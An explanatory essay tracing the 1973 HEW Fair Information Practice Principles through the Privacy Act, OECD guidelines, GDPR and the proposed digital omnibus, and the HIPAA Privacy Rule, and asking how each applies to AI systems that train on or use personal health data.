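# The Fair Information Practice Principles of 1973 as a Benchmark for AI Systems That Handle Personal Health Data

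## The 1973 report and its five principles

The Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs) are rules for organizations that keep records about people, such as hospitals, insurers and government offices. Versions differ in number and wording, but they descend from *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a July 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). The report sets out five principles. No record system may be secret. People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organization uses that information. They must be able to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. They must also be able to correct their records. Finally, the organization must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use and must guard against misuse.

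Lawmakers in many countries have since built privacy statutes on principles of this kind, and *Fair Information Practices* (Gellman, 2025) dates the international agreement on them to the late 1970s. That long acceptance makes them an obvious benchmark for newer technology, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems that handle personal health data. Personal health data here means information about an identifiable person's body, mind, care or treatment, including anything inferred from other data. The HEW committee's definition of personal data already covered measurements, test scores and medical treatment, as well as anything that gives a clear basis for inferring something about a person, such as the mere fact of admission to an institution. The committee counted a record as identifiable, even without a name, if its contents made it possible to identify someone with reasonable certainty.

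### Why HEW set up the committee

HEW's agencies, which then included the Social Security Administration, depended on records about people, and a program like Medicare could not have operated without computers to process them. Ware (2000), who had chaired the committee, recalled two worries that led to its creation. Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of HEW, feared that government might misuse the personal information his agencies held, and Congress had been discussing whether to make the Social Security number a universal identifier. Richardson asked the committee what harm automated record systems might do, what safeguards might prevent it, what redress people should have, and what to do about the Social Security number.

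Frances Grommers, a physician who lectured at the Harvard School of Public Health, chaired the committee from May 1972 until January 1973, when she had to step down. Willis Ware, an electrical engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, replaced her and led the committee until it finished its work. He had helped to design one of the first electronic computers, according to *Willis Ware*, a tribute by EPIC, a privacy group he later advised. The membership list has 25 names, including a hospital director, the head of a medical computing company, a Harvard law professor, two state legislators and a union official. It also includes Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist whose program ELIZA had imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation a few years earlier.

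By the committee's own account, many of its members saw little urgency at the first meetings, and some expected better access controls to solve the problem. Testimony from more than 100 witnesses from over 50 organizations changed their minds. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle later published transcripts of six of the meetings, along with a 1972 memo that first sketched the principles. According to his summary, which the World Privacy Forum's *New Privacy Resource* reproduces, the members were already discussing the limits of anonymization and the problem of re-identification, in which someone works out whose record a nameless record is.

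The HEW committee learned that computerized record checks could produce errors on a large scale. The National Driver Register let each state check license applicants against other states' lists of revoked licenses. Because checking was cheap, most states checked everybody. The computer found about 5,000 possible matches a day, clerks cut these to about 500 probable ones, and roughly a quarter of those were wrong. About 125 people a day might therefore have had to prove that no state had revoked their license, and at least one state put the whole burden of proof on them.

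A health system made a deeper impression on the committee. An HEW agency had built it on an Indian reservation in the Southwest, in an area about the size of Connecticut, to keep a complete medical file from birth to death on each of about 14,000 people. One part logged every contact with the clinics. Another looked for patterns of illness and identified "high risk" groups. A third, the "surveillance" part, tracked whether each patient had taken the tests on the facility's schedule, so that a doctor could press for the missing ones at the next visit. The committee called the system an elegant tool and doubted that the patients would be better off without it. It also saw that the system could be used to label and steer people who had little say in how it worked. The system's staff told the committee more than once how useful it was to know that a patient with a scratched wrist, who blamed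 a rusty nail, had once been treated for an emotional disorder. The committee did not claim to know whether the clinic would send that patient home with a bandage and a tetanus shot or commit him as a potential suicide.

From cases like these it concluded that record systems could now affect people far more easily than people could affect record systems.

### Parallel work in Europe

Other countries had the same worry, in some cases sooner. The committee's members read reports from Canada, Britain and Sweden, and an appendix surveyed developments abroad. In October 1970 the West German state of Hesse had passed what the committee described as the world's first statute aimed specifically at automated data processing. The statute covered only the state government's files, and the committee thought it protected the integrity of those files more than citizens' interests in them. Hesse's new Data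 Protection Commissioner struggled in the job, and learned that a university clinic had a computer only when a newspaper reported a fire there.

Sweden went further, passing a Data Law after public opposition to a census designed for computer processing. The law took effect in July 1973, the month of the American report. Nobody could set up an automated system of personal data without a license from a new Data Inspectorate. People could see their data free of charge, and an organization needed their consent for any new use.

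In 1972 Britain's Younger Committee, whose remit covered only private organizations, published ten safeguards. Several closely resemble the American principles, including the rules that an organization should hold information for a specific purpose and have some way of correcting mistakes. But the British list also included a rule that organizations should collect only the minimum they need, which none of the five American principles requires. The HEW committee asked anyone planning a new system to consider whether it could work without collecting the data, but did not make this a principle. An assessor who applies only the five principles could therefore pass a health system that collects far more data than it needs, as long as the system is open and accurate and keeps to its stated purposes.

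### Mutuality

Writers on privacy in the 1960s mostly defined it as a person's control over what others may learn about him. The HEW committee thought this definition fit records poorly, because a record usually comes from dealings between two parties who both have an interest in it. For example, a patient wants the clinic to remember his penicillin allergy, while the clinic needs an accurate account of what it prescribed and could not work if patients deleted whatever they disliked. The committee therefore rejected sole control by the individual, but it was equally firm in rejecting sole control by organizations, which commonly treated records as theirs alone.

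The 1973 report proposed a principle of "mutuality", which gives a person the right to take part in deciding what goes into their record and what the organization discloses or does with it. If no procedure lets the person take part, recording or using the information is an unfair practice unless a law specifically authorizes it.

Mutuality is a rule about procedure, as the committee admitted. It does not specify in advance which data an organization may record or why, so two clinics could follow it faithfully and end up with very different files. Mutuality is also in some tension with the third of the five principles, which gives the individual something close to a veto. The two are compatible if one reads the veto as covering only changes to the original agreement. A patient who comes for treatment has agreed to let doctors, but no one else, read his chart.

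### The five principles and a patient's record

The reservation clinic can serve as the example, with the patient of the scratched wrist and the old note about an emotional disorder.

In its rule against secret systems, the committee wanted the public to know a system's character and purposes as well as its existence. Patients know that doctors keep charts, but they may well not know that the same computer sorts them into risk groups or lists the tests they have missed. A clinic that disclosed its charts but not its risk lists would therefore fall short of the rule.

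Under the second principle, a patient can find out what his record contains and how the clinic has used it, including who has read it. Doctors at the time often withheld records when they judged that the contents would harm the patient. The HEW committee considered and rejected this practice. A doctor may warn the patient, but should give him the data if he still wants them. The committee also wanted the data to be in a form the patient could understand, which rules out a page of codes.

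The third principle, purpose limitation, is that data obtained for one purpose may not be used for another without consent or legal authority. The clinic wrote the note to treat him, so it could not pass the note to an employer or a licensing board unless he agreed. Such further use is called secondary use, and it need not be sinister. The committee pointed out that driver-license files usually contained medical information about disabilities, so a mailing list drawn from those files could expose something private about everyone on it.

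Suppose the patient reads the note and objects that he was grieving and was never diagnosed with a disorder. The fourth principle gives him a way to have the record corrected or amended. If the clinic disagrees and keeps its entry, the committee's detailed rules require it to record his version too and include it whenever it shares the disputed entry.

The fifth principle requires the organization to make sure data are reliable "for their intended use", whether or not anyone complains. An old note may be reliable enough to prompt a doctor's question but far too thin to justify committing a man to hospital. Identifying people was another difficulty, because many people on the reservation went by several names, and a test result could easily end up in the wrong file. The principle also covers misuse, and the committee worried less about intruders than about insiders. It found that most leaks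 came from employees who were authorized to open the files but took bribes or did favors for outsiders.

### From principles to enforceable rules

The committee regarded the five principles as the basis for a federal law, a Code of Fair Information Practice, and drafted the requirements for it. Later summaries often reproduce only the principles.

Each organization would name one person with immediate responsibility for the system, so that a dissatisfied patient had someone to go to. Once a year it would publish a notice. The notice had to give

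- the system's name, nature and purposes;
- the categories and number of people in it;
- the categories of data, and which of them were on computer;
- the policy on storage, retention and disposal;
- the categories of sources;
- every type of use, with the classes of users;
- the steps by which a person could ask whether he was in the system, see his data and contest them;
- the name, title and address of the responsible person.

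Anyone planning to create or expand a system had to give notice early enough for the people affected to comment. The reservation system had started without its "high risk" categories and added them as it grew, which seems to be the kind of expansion the committee had in mind.

The organization would also log every access to the data and every use of them, with the identity of everyone who had received them. The log was meant partly to catch leaks and partly to help correct errors. The committee had learned from the FBI's national crime computer that a correction cannot reach everyone who holds the wrong version of a record if nobody knows who received it. A patient who could ask for the log could tell each recipient about the mistake.

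Under the HEW committee's test for purpose limitation, an organization could use identifiable data only for the stated purposes of the system "as reasonably understood by the individual", unless that person gave explicit and informed consent. So a vague phrase in a notice would not protect a clinic if an ordinary patient would have read it more narrowly. If the organization later widened its purposes, it had to publish a new notice and obtain the consent of everyone already in the system, which for the reservation clinic would have meant asking some 14,000 people.

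People could contest the accuracy, completeness and relevance of their data, and whether the organization still needed to keep it. The organization had to remove outdated data from its computer files. If it received a subpoena for someone's data, it had to notify that person before releasing the data. To protect whistleblowers, each organization had to set penalties for any employee who helped punish someone for exposing an unfair practice to the authorities, the press or any member of the public.

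The committee proposed enforcing the principles with civil and criminal penalties. Courts would be able to issue injunctions, and individuals could sue, alone or as a class, for actual, liquidated and punitive damages and for their lawyers' fees. The committee considered a federal agency that would license every system, roughly as Sweden did, but decided that it would be costly and complicated and would lack public support. It also doubted that a bare legal right to privacy would help, since judges would still have to work out what the right meant for records. It relied mainly on lawsuits, although it had itself objected that few people can afford to sue a well-defended organization and that many never discover that a record caused their trouble. Punitive damages, class actions and the recovery of fees were meant to address this objection, but nobody can say whether they would have succeeded.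 Congress adopted part of the scheme in the Privacy Act of 1974, but, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles* notes, the United States never put the principles into one general federal law.

The committee allowed exceptions only by statute, and only where a societal interest was clearly paramount. It said that a societal interest did not include an organization's convenience or efficiency, the preference of a professional group, or the welfare of the people in the files as the system's operators defined it. A hospital could not have justified withholding records because doctors preferred it or because the hospital was sure this was good for patients.

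### Separate rules for statistics

All these rights apply to what the committee called administrative systems, which hold data to make decisions about individuals, such as whether to treat, insure, hire or pay them. The committee wrote a second set of rules for statistical systems, which hold data only for statistics or research and never to affect any one person.

The committee first planned to exclude statistical systems because it assumed that their data were anonymous or protected by law. It then found that many research files named people and were open to subpoena. In 1969, a New Jersey prosecutor subpoenaed the payment histories of 14 families in a guaranteed-income experiment because he suspected them of welfare fraud. The research company's contract with its funders promised strict confidentiality, but that promise had no legal force against the subpoena.

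| Requirement | Administrative system | Statistical system |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person, security, whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly public notice | Yes | Yes, including the legal basis for confidentiality |
| Consent for uses outside the stated purposes | Yes | Yes |
| Person can see the data | On request | Only before a compelled disclosure |
| Person can learn who used the data | Yes | No |
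| Person can contest and correct the data | Yes | No |
| Log of every access | Yes | No |
| Accuracy standard and removal of stale data | Yes | No |
| Outside experts can reanalyze the data | If the organization publishes findings from them | Yes |
| Protection from subpoenas | Notice to the person | Immunity, under a new statute |

A person gains little by inspecting a file that can never affect him, and the HEW committee thought that thousands of requests would burden research to no useful end. In place of access, he gets a stronger promise that the data will stay where they are. The committee's principle was that no one must be harmed as a consequence of taking part in research. Because statistics also shape public policy, the committee wanted other researchers to be able to check the results, so its statistical rules provide for reanalysis instead of the personal access provided for in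 its administrative rules.

The protections for statistical files depend on those files being used only for statistics, so the committee recommended that organizations process and store statistical and administrative data separately. A clerk who can see a research answer about race or family life may let it influence a decision about benefits. People who fill in one form for both purposes cannot tell which answers they may refuse. One state agency had been asking student-loan applicants for their sex and grades, but told the committee that neither was of any value to the program. Separation also makes it clear which files should be immune from subpoena. But the committee judged that this advice would be hard to apply uniformly and kept it out of the enforceable code, which left separation with less legal backing than any other part of the scheme.

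The reservation system shows how easily statistical findings could affect the treatment of individuals. Its statistical part studied the whole population to find high-risk groups, and its clinics then gave special attention to members of those groups, so a finding about many people became a label on each member. The committee called this danger "statistical stereotyping." It thought people should be able to learn of such a label and dispute it, though it expected an individual acting alone to have trouble winning. People now disagree about whether a model that learns from thousands of patients should count as a statistical system.

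### Training, use and three kinds of AI system

Most current AI models are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model. They run it on examples, measure how far its output is from what they want, and adjust the parameters slightly to bring it closer, repeating this many millions of times. After training, someone gives the model a question or a scan, and it computes an answer, normally without changing its parameters.

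Personal health data can enter an AI system during training or use. When a man pastes his blood results into a chatbot and asks what they mean, the results are input to a finished model. The company may also store the conversation, and the stored copy is a record in the ordinary 1973 sense, which he could ask to see or correct. If the company later trains a new model on the conversation, his results will slightly affect the parameters that shape its answers to everyone else. This is a secondary use unless he understood from the start that training was one of the purposes. The new model will contain no separate record of him that anyone could open and correct.

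Who holds the data, and whether the patient knows it, depends a good deal on the kind of system. Consumer health assistants, which companies sell or give directly to the public, answer health questions, often with access to the person's medical records. The person at least knows they are using one. Clinicians' tools draft visit notes, summarize long charts or mark suspicious areas on X-rays, and a patient may never hear that one was used in their care. Other models are trained on past patient records in bulk, for instance to predict which people on a ward are about to get worse. The patients in those records may have gone home years ago. The categories overlap, since a hospital can train a model on its own files and then give it to its doctors, and a chart used for training can later be used as input.

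## From the 1973 code to the GDPR

The HEW committee drafted its code for every automated system that held personal data, inside or outside government. Congress soon took up the principles but applied them only to federal agencies. European lawmakers, who had started on the same problem separately, went on to write general laws that included several rules the American committee had rejected or never considered. The most important of those laws today is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

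### The Privacy Act of 1974

The bill that became the Privacy Act, as introduced in 1974, covered state and local governments and other organizations as well as the federal executive branch. Senators had narrowed it to the executive branch by the time the Committee on Government Operations issued *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974). The report quotes the five HEW principles in full. It also quotes Alan Westin, who had directed a study of data banks for the National Academy of Sciences. Westin warned that if Congress waited, agencies would build systems so large and expensive that adding people's rights later might mean interrupting vital services.

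*History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975) matched each of the five principles to a provision of the act. Agencies had to publish a yearly notice of their record systems. People could read and copy their records, ask for an account of disclosures, and request amendments, with a review if the agency refused. Agencies also had to keep records accurate, relevant, timely and complete, and protect them. Congress went beyond the five principles in one respect by allowing agencies to keep only information relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or presidential order.

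The Privacy Act of 1974 would have covered the reservation clinic, whose system an HEW agency had built, but not a private hospital treating the same patients. As late as 1997, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that only about half the states had similar acts for state agencies, and only a handful of those acts covered local government.

The Privacy Act of 1974 weakened purpose limitation more than any other principle. The HEW committee would have confined an organization to the purposes that the individual reasonably understood. The act instead lets an agency disclose a record without consent for any "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the record was collected. The agency itself draws up and publishes the list of these uses. It can also disclose records without consent to staff who need them for their duties, for the census, to Congress, in response to law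 enforcement requests or court orders, and in emergencies affecting someone's health or safety. The CIA and criminal law enforcement agencies can exempt whole systems of records from most of the act.

The act also defines a record system narrowly, covering only files from which an agency retrieves records by a person's name or identifying number. A collection that staff search only by diagnosis is not covered, even if every record in it carries a name. A training set for an AI model could easily be such a collection, because nobody needs to look up a patient in it.

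The act permits agencies to set up special procedures for disclosing medical and psychological records. These procedures could again allow doctors to withhold records, a practice the HEW committee had rejected.

The committee had also counted on lawsuits with punitive damages. The act allows only actual damages, and only for intentional or willful violations. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot with HIV, had told the Social Security Administration about his condition when he applied for disability benefits but hidden it from the aviation authority. The agency gave his information to transport investigators. A trial court found that the government had violated the act, but in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Supreme Court held that "actual damages" do not include mental or emotional distress, and Cooper had claimed no other harm.

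### The commission of 1977

The Senate's bill would have created an independent Privacy Protection Commission with power to subpoena witnesses, investigate complaints and examine plans for new federal data banks. The House and Senate settled their differences informally as the session was ending. According to Bushkin and Schaen, they left no joint report, only two staff analyses that differ in places. The compromise replaced the proposed commission with a temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission, which could investigate and make recommendations but could not give agencies orders. Ware, who had chaired the HEW committee, became the study commission's vice chairman.

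The result was the Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), which has separate chapters on credit, insurance, employment, medical care, research and other fields. The commission found eight principles in the Privacy Act where HEW had listed five, mainly because it separated collection, internal use and disclosure to outsiders, and counted accountability as a principle. It also advised against simply extending the act to private organizations and proposed measures suited to each field. This departed from HEW's plan for one code that would cover a clinic, a bank and an employer. American law has since mostly gone field by field, and general federal rules for health records came only under HIPAA, the health privacy law of 1996.

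### The OECD guidelines

By the late 1970s several European countries had privacy laws, and governments worried that differences between these laws would obstruct international business. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 24 members included the United States, adopted guidelines in 1980 to protect privacy and keep data moving across borders.

The guidelines contain eight principles: collection limitation, data quality, purpose specification, use limitation, security safeguards, openness, individual participation and accountability. Collection limitation has no counterpart among the five HEW principles. An organization should limit the data it collects and obtain them lawfully, fairly and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent. Data must also be relevant to their purpose.

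The OECD also added details. An organization must specify its purposes by the time it collects the data. If it refuses someone access to their data, it must give reasons, and the person can challenge the refusal. Someone who successfully challenges data about them can have the data erased as well as corrected.

The OECD guidelines weakened the individual's veto over new uses of their data. An organization may use data for its original purposes or for others "not incompatible" with them. Any other use requires consent or the authority of law. A hospital could argue that training a diagnostic model is compatible with treating patients, and the guidelines give no test for deciding whether it is right. They are also not binding. A 2013 revision put more weight on accountability and on notifying people of serious data breaches but, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse notes, left the eight principles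 unchanged.

### Convention 108 and the 1995 directive

In January 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened Convention 108 for signature. It was the first binding international treaty on data protection. Much of it resembles the OECD guidelines, but it singles out certain kinds of data, including health data. Countries that join may not allow automatic processing of such data unless their law provides appropriate safeguards. The OECD's experts had discussed a list of sensitive data but failed to agree on one.

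The European Union's 1995 directive was much more detailed. It required member states to write its rules into national law. Organizations needed one of a fixed set of legal grounds to process personal data, and the directive prohibited them from processing health data, with exceptions. People gained some protection against important decisions made by computer alone, and each country needed an independent authority with powers to investigate and intervene. The directive also restricted transfers to countries without "adequate" protection. In 1997 Privacy Rights Clearinghouse doubted whether the American field-by-field approach would qualify.

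### How much of this is American?

Gellman writes that many national privacy laws share fair information practices, but similar rules can have separate origins. The work in Hesse, Britain and Sweden came before the HEW report, and the committee had read some of it, so at this stage ideas were moving from Europe to the United States at least as much as in the other direction.

American influence is easiest to see in the OECD guidelines, because the United States helped draft them and their rules on openness, access and purpose clearly resemble those of 1973. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse calls the 1995 directive an evolution of the guidelines, but the directive's preamble describes its principles as giving substance to and amplifying those of Convention 108.

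Several features of the European rules have clear local origins. Germany's federal law of 1977 already prohibited processing personal data unless a law or the person allowed it, which is the idea behind the GDPR's list of legal grounds. France's law of 1978 restricted decisions that rested on automated profiles. Sweden had a regulator from the start, and its Data Law made it harder to get a license for a file about people's illnesses. The 1973 report can therefore be called the direct source of the Privacy Act and one of several sources of the GDPR.

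### What the GDPR contains

The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Its duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to process the data. The table compares the GDPR's main provisions with the earlier lists.

| HEW, 1973 | OECD, 1980 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| No secret record systems | Openness | Articles 5(1)(a) and 12–14: transparency, and information given to each person |
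| A way to find out what a record contains and how the organization uses it | Individual participation | Articles 12, 15 and 20: access, and a portable copy of some data |
| No new purpose without consent | Purpose specification; use limitation | Articles 5(1)(b), 6(4), 18 and 21: compatible purposes, restriction, objection |
| A way to correct or amend a record | Individual participation | Articles 16, 17 and 19: correction, erasure, telling recipients |
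| Reliable data, precautions against misuse | Data quality; security safeguards | Articles 5(1)(d), 5(1)(f), 25 and 32: accuracy, protection by design, security |
| None | Collection limitation; relevance, under data quality | Articles 5(1)(c), 5(1)(e) and 25: data minimization, limited storage |
| A responsible person, in the detailed rules only | Accountability | Article 5(2): the controller must be able to show that it complies |
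| None | Lawful and fair collection, but no list of grounds | Article 6: a legal basis for all processing |
| None | None | Article 9: special protection for health data, among others |
| None | None | Article 22: limits on automated decisions |

The 1973 principles let an organization build whatever record system it liked, as long as it ran the system fairly. Article 6 of the GDPR requires the organization to show first that its processing rests on one of six legal grounds: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not override. The data minimization rule then limits the organization to the data it needs for the purpose of the processing. A developer who wants every field in a hospital's database because some might turn out to be useful will have trouble complying with this rule.

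An organization planning to process health data on a large scale must also carry out an impact assessment. It must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary, and set out the risks to people and how it will address those risks. If the risk remains high, the organization must consult the regulator before starting. HEW had proposed only advance notice and a chance for the public to comment.

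Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions for contracts, laws and explicit consent are tighter where the decision uses health data. Many clinical tools seem to fall outside the article because a doctor makes the final decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital's risk score if the staff nearly always followed it.

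Under the GDPR, regulators can investigate an organization, order it to stop processing personal data, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A patient can complain to a regulator without hiring a lawyer, an option missing from HEW's proposal, which relied on lawsuits.

HEW asked for more than the GDPR does on a few points. It wanted people to be able to learn the identity of everyone who had used their data. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice decided that under the GDPR a person can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but usually not which employees did so. The GDPR also has no equivalent of the immunity from subpoena that HEW wanted for research files.

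### Health data used to train AI

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "data concerning health" unless one of its exceptions applies. The Court of Justice reads the term broadly. In 2024 it held that a customer's online order of medicines sold only in pharmacies was health data, even when the medicines needed no prescription, because conclusions about someone's health could be drawn from it. This reading is close to HEW's view that personal data include anything that gives a clear basis for inference.

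A hospital that wants to train a model on ten years of charts to predict which patients are about to get worse needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. A public hospital can probably rely on its public task. The hospital also needs an exception under Article 9. Explicit consent would be enough, but the hospital would have to find and ask thousands of former patients. Another exception covers the provision and management of health care by people bound to secrecy. This exception clearly covers keeping the charts and using a finished tool in treatment, but it is less certain that it covers building the tool.

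The remaining exception, for scientific research, works together with two other provisions. Article 5 treats research as compatible with the original purpose of collection, so the hospital does not violate purpose limitation merely because it collected the charts for treatment. Article 89 requires safeguards for such research. The hospital must use data that no longer identify anyone if the research can succeed with them. Otherwise, it should normally at least pseudonymize the records, which means replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes and storing the key separately.

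The research exception, however, needs a basis in EU or national law. National laws differ, and Article 9 also lets each country add conditions for health data, so a project that is lawful in one member state may not be lawful in another. A newer EU law, the European Health Data Space, adds a separate route for reusing health data in research.

Patients have weaker rights once the research rules apply. National law may limit access, correction and objection where these would seriously impair the research. The right to erasure does not apply where it would do the same. A hospital that obtained the charts from elsewhere may not have to inform each patient if that would take disproportionate effort. HEW likewise gave up access and correction for statistical systems, in return for a promise that the data would never affect any individual. The GDPR's preamble has a similar safeguard for statistics,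 whose results must not support decisions about a particular person, but none for research. The hospital can therefore train its model under the research rules and then, on a separate legal basis, use it in patient care. European guidance calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether the finished model still contains personal data.

Companies can also rely on the research rules, because the preamble's description of research includes technological development and privately funded work. The line between research and ordinary product development is unclear, and a company improving a consumer health assistant is near it. If the company wants to train on blood results that a user pasted into a chat, asking for the user's explicit consent is safer than relying on the research rules. A legitimate interest under Article 6 is not enough for health data, because Article 9 has no matching exception.

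Article 9 poses a further difficulty for developers of general-purpose chatbots, who train on enormous collections of web text in which people discuss their own illnesses and other people's. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* says that AI training "runs straight into this rule". The article allows the use of data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but this exception does not cover a post about a sister's illness.

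### The proposals to amend it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its promoters expected savings of €5 billion by 2029. The changes to the AI Act, a separate law on AI products, have been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are still only proposed.

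The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that data would not count as personal for an organization merely because someone else could identify the person. It also wanted to name legitimate interest as a ground for AI development and to create an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data left over in training sets. The Council of the EU collected member states' comments on an earlier draft. In its comments, Latvia objected to the wider exceptions for AI, arguing that privacy law should not favor a single technology.

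The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data, as the EU's data protection authorities had urged. They also kept much of the rest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives the most detail on the provisions that matter for health data:

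- A new Article 88bis would allow AI developers and operators to process personal data on the basis of a legitimate interest, with safeguards and a right to object.
- Health data could be present in training data only incidentally. A developer who found them would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.
- Under a new Article 25a, pseudonymized data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them.
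- Organizations would have to report a data breach to the regulator only if it probably meant a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72.

Most of the public argument has been about Article 88bis. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer behind the campaign group noyb, calls it "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the article would presume that a company's interest prevails, even for data that people typed into a website decades ago. Cornelißen argues that a company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, because the article refers back to the ordinary rule on legitimate interest. On that reading, noyb's word "automatically" is too strong, though a law that expressly names AI development would presumably favour the company. noyb's claim that the right to object adds nothing new is better supported, since the GDPR already contains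 that right. ztfr.eu adds that the right is largely theoretical once a developer has trained a model on the data.

For medical records, Article 25a may matter more. A hospital that sent pseudonymized charts to an AI company would still be processing personal data and would need a legal basis for sending them. But if the company had no means of working out who the patients were, the charts would not be personal data in its hands, and neither Article 9 nor the patients' rights would bind it. Much would then depend on how hard it is to identify someone from ten years of diagnoses, dates and test results. Under the proposal, the European Data Protection Board, the EU's joint body of regulators, would explain what adequate pseudonymization looks like in practice.

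Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. *Ranking* (2026) by noyb counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of Parliament on the GDPR and online tracking. *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 notice from Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that wants the changes to go further, reports that Parliament has paused its talks because of a split inside its largest group, the center-right EPP. February now looks optimistic. Until the institutions agree on a text, hospitals and AI developers have to work with the current Article 9.

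## American rules for health data

The study commission of 1977 advised Congress to write privacy rules field by field, and Congress has done so in no obvious order. It had already covered school records in 1974, and it added video rentals in 1988, data that websites collect from children in 1998, and bank customers' data in 1999. Most medical records had no federal privacy rules until the end of 2000, twelve years after video rental records were protected.

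The two bodies of law that matter most for health data are the HIPAA privacy rules, which cover hospitals and insurers, and the general consumer protection law that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces against most other businesses.

### Notice, choice, access and security

In the late 1990s the FTC began to examine commercial websites, which collected a great deal of personal information under no general privacy law. It took its standard for them from the fair information practices. Its 1998 report to Congress listed notice, choice, access and "integrity/security", with enforcement as a fifth element. Two years later the word "integrity" had gone. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), testimony that its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, gave to a Senate committee, defines the four-part version:

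- Notice: a website tells people clearly what it collects and how, what it does with the data, and who else receives or collects them.
- Choice: people can choose whether the website uses their data for anything beyond the purpose they gave them for, such as marketing or disclosure to other companies.
- Access: people have reasonable access to their data and a reasonable chance to correct or delete them.
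- Security: the website takes reasonable steps to protect the data.

Surveys had shown that most websites did not meet this standard, and a majority of the commissioners asked Congress to make it law for consumer websites. Congress never did, but the short list became a common American summary of the principles.

The FTC's version is much weaker than the original. Purpose limitation had required consent for any new use, but the FTC asked only that websites "offer consumers choices", which allows a company to go ahead unless the customer finds the right setting and objects. The FTC itself seems to have thought this was too weak for medicine. In the same testimony, it said it had "strongly supported" an opt-in rule for health providers who wanted to use patients' data for other purposes.

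The four-part version dropped the duty to keep data reliable, so an error is discovered only if a customer asks for the data, reads them and objects. That may be enough for a mailing address, but few patients would notice a wrong potassium level.

The FTC narrowed the ban on secret systems to a duty on each website to inform its own visitors. A company that bought its data from others and did not deal with consumers would not have had to notify anyone. But the FTC went further than the HEW committee in one respect, by proposing to let people delete their data.

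A consumer health assistant could therefore pass the four-part test while training on its users' conversations by default and answering from a chart full of mistakes. It would need only a clear notice, an opt-out, a way to view and correct the data, and decent security.

### The HIPAA Privacy Rule

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is mainly about insurance coverage and electronic billing. It gave Congress three years to pass a privacy law for medical records and required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write regulations if Congress did not. Congress missed the deadline, and HHS issued the Privacy Rule in December 2000, 27 years after an advisory committee to HEW, as the department was called until 1980, had proposed the principles.

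The HIPAA Privacy Rule addresses secret record systems by requiring hospitals to give patients a notice of privacy practices on their first visit. The notice must describe how the hospital may use and disclose records, set out the patient's rights and name a contact for complaints. It does not have to list the hospital's record systems or the software that processes the records. If a hospital starts using AI to calculate a risk score from every patient's chart, the general wording of its existing notice probably covers that use.

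Patients can see and copy the records a hospital uses to make decisions about them, normally within 30 days. HHS largely agreed with the HEW committee that doctors should not withhold records for the patient's own good. It made exceptions for cases where a health professional judges that access would probably endanger someone's life or physical safety, and for the separate notes that therapists keep on counseling sessions.

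The second principle also entitles people to find out how an organization uses their data, but the rule gives them much less of this information. A patient can ask for a list of disclosures over the past six years, but the hospital can leave out those made for treatment, payment and its own operations, which make up most disclosures. The list also does not show which hospital staff opened the chart.

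The rule applies purpose limitation by requiring the patient's permission for some uses and not others. A hospital needs no consent to use records for treatment, payment or "health care operations". The 2000 version would have made most providers obtain consent even for these, but HHS removed that requirement in 2002, before providers had to comply. The hospital can also disclose records without consent for certain public purposes, including disease reporting, court proceedings and some police work. For most other uses, including selling records and most marketing, the patient has to sign an authorization.

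The category of operations matters most for AI because it includes quality improvement. A hospital that trains a model to predict which of its own patients will get worse can argue that it is improving its care. If its main aim is knowledge that others can use, the work is research, and the hospital needs either the patients' authorization or a waiver from a review board. The rule also doesn't apply if the hospital first removes identifying details. The HEW committee would have asked whether patients reasonably understood that the hospital might use their charts to build software, which HIPAA does not require the hospital to consider.

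For purposes other than treatment, a hospital must normally use and disclose only the minimum records necessary. This requirement goes beyond the five principles. It resembles the GDPR's data minimization but does not restrict what the hospital collects.

The correction procedure is close to the committee's. The patient who disputed the old note about an emotional disorder could ask the clinic to amend it. The clinic would normally have 60 days to answer and could refuse if it considered the note accurate and complete. He could then file a statement of disagreement, which the clinic would include whenever it disclosed the note.

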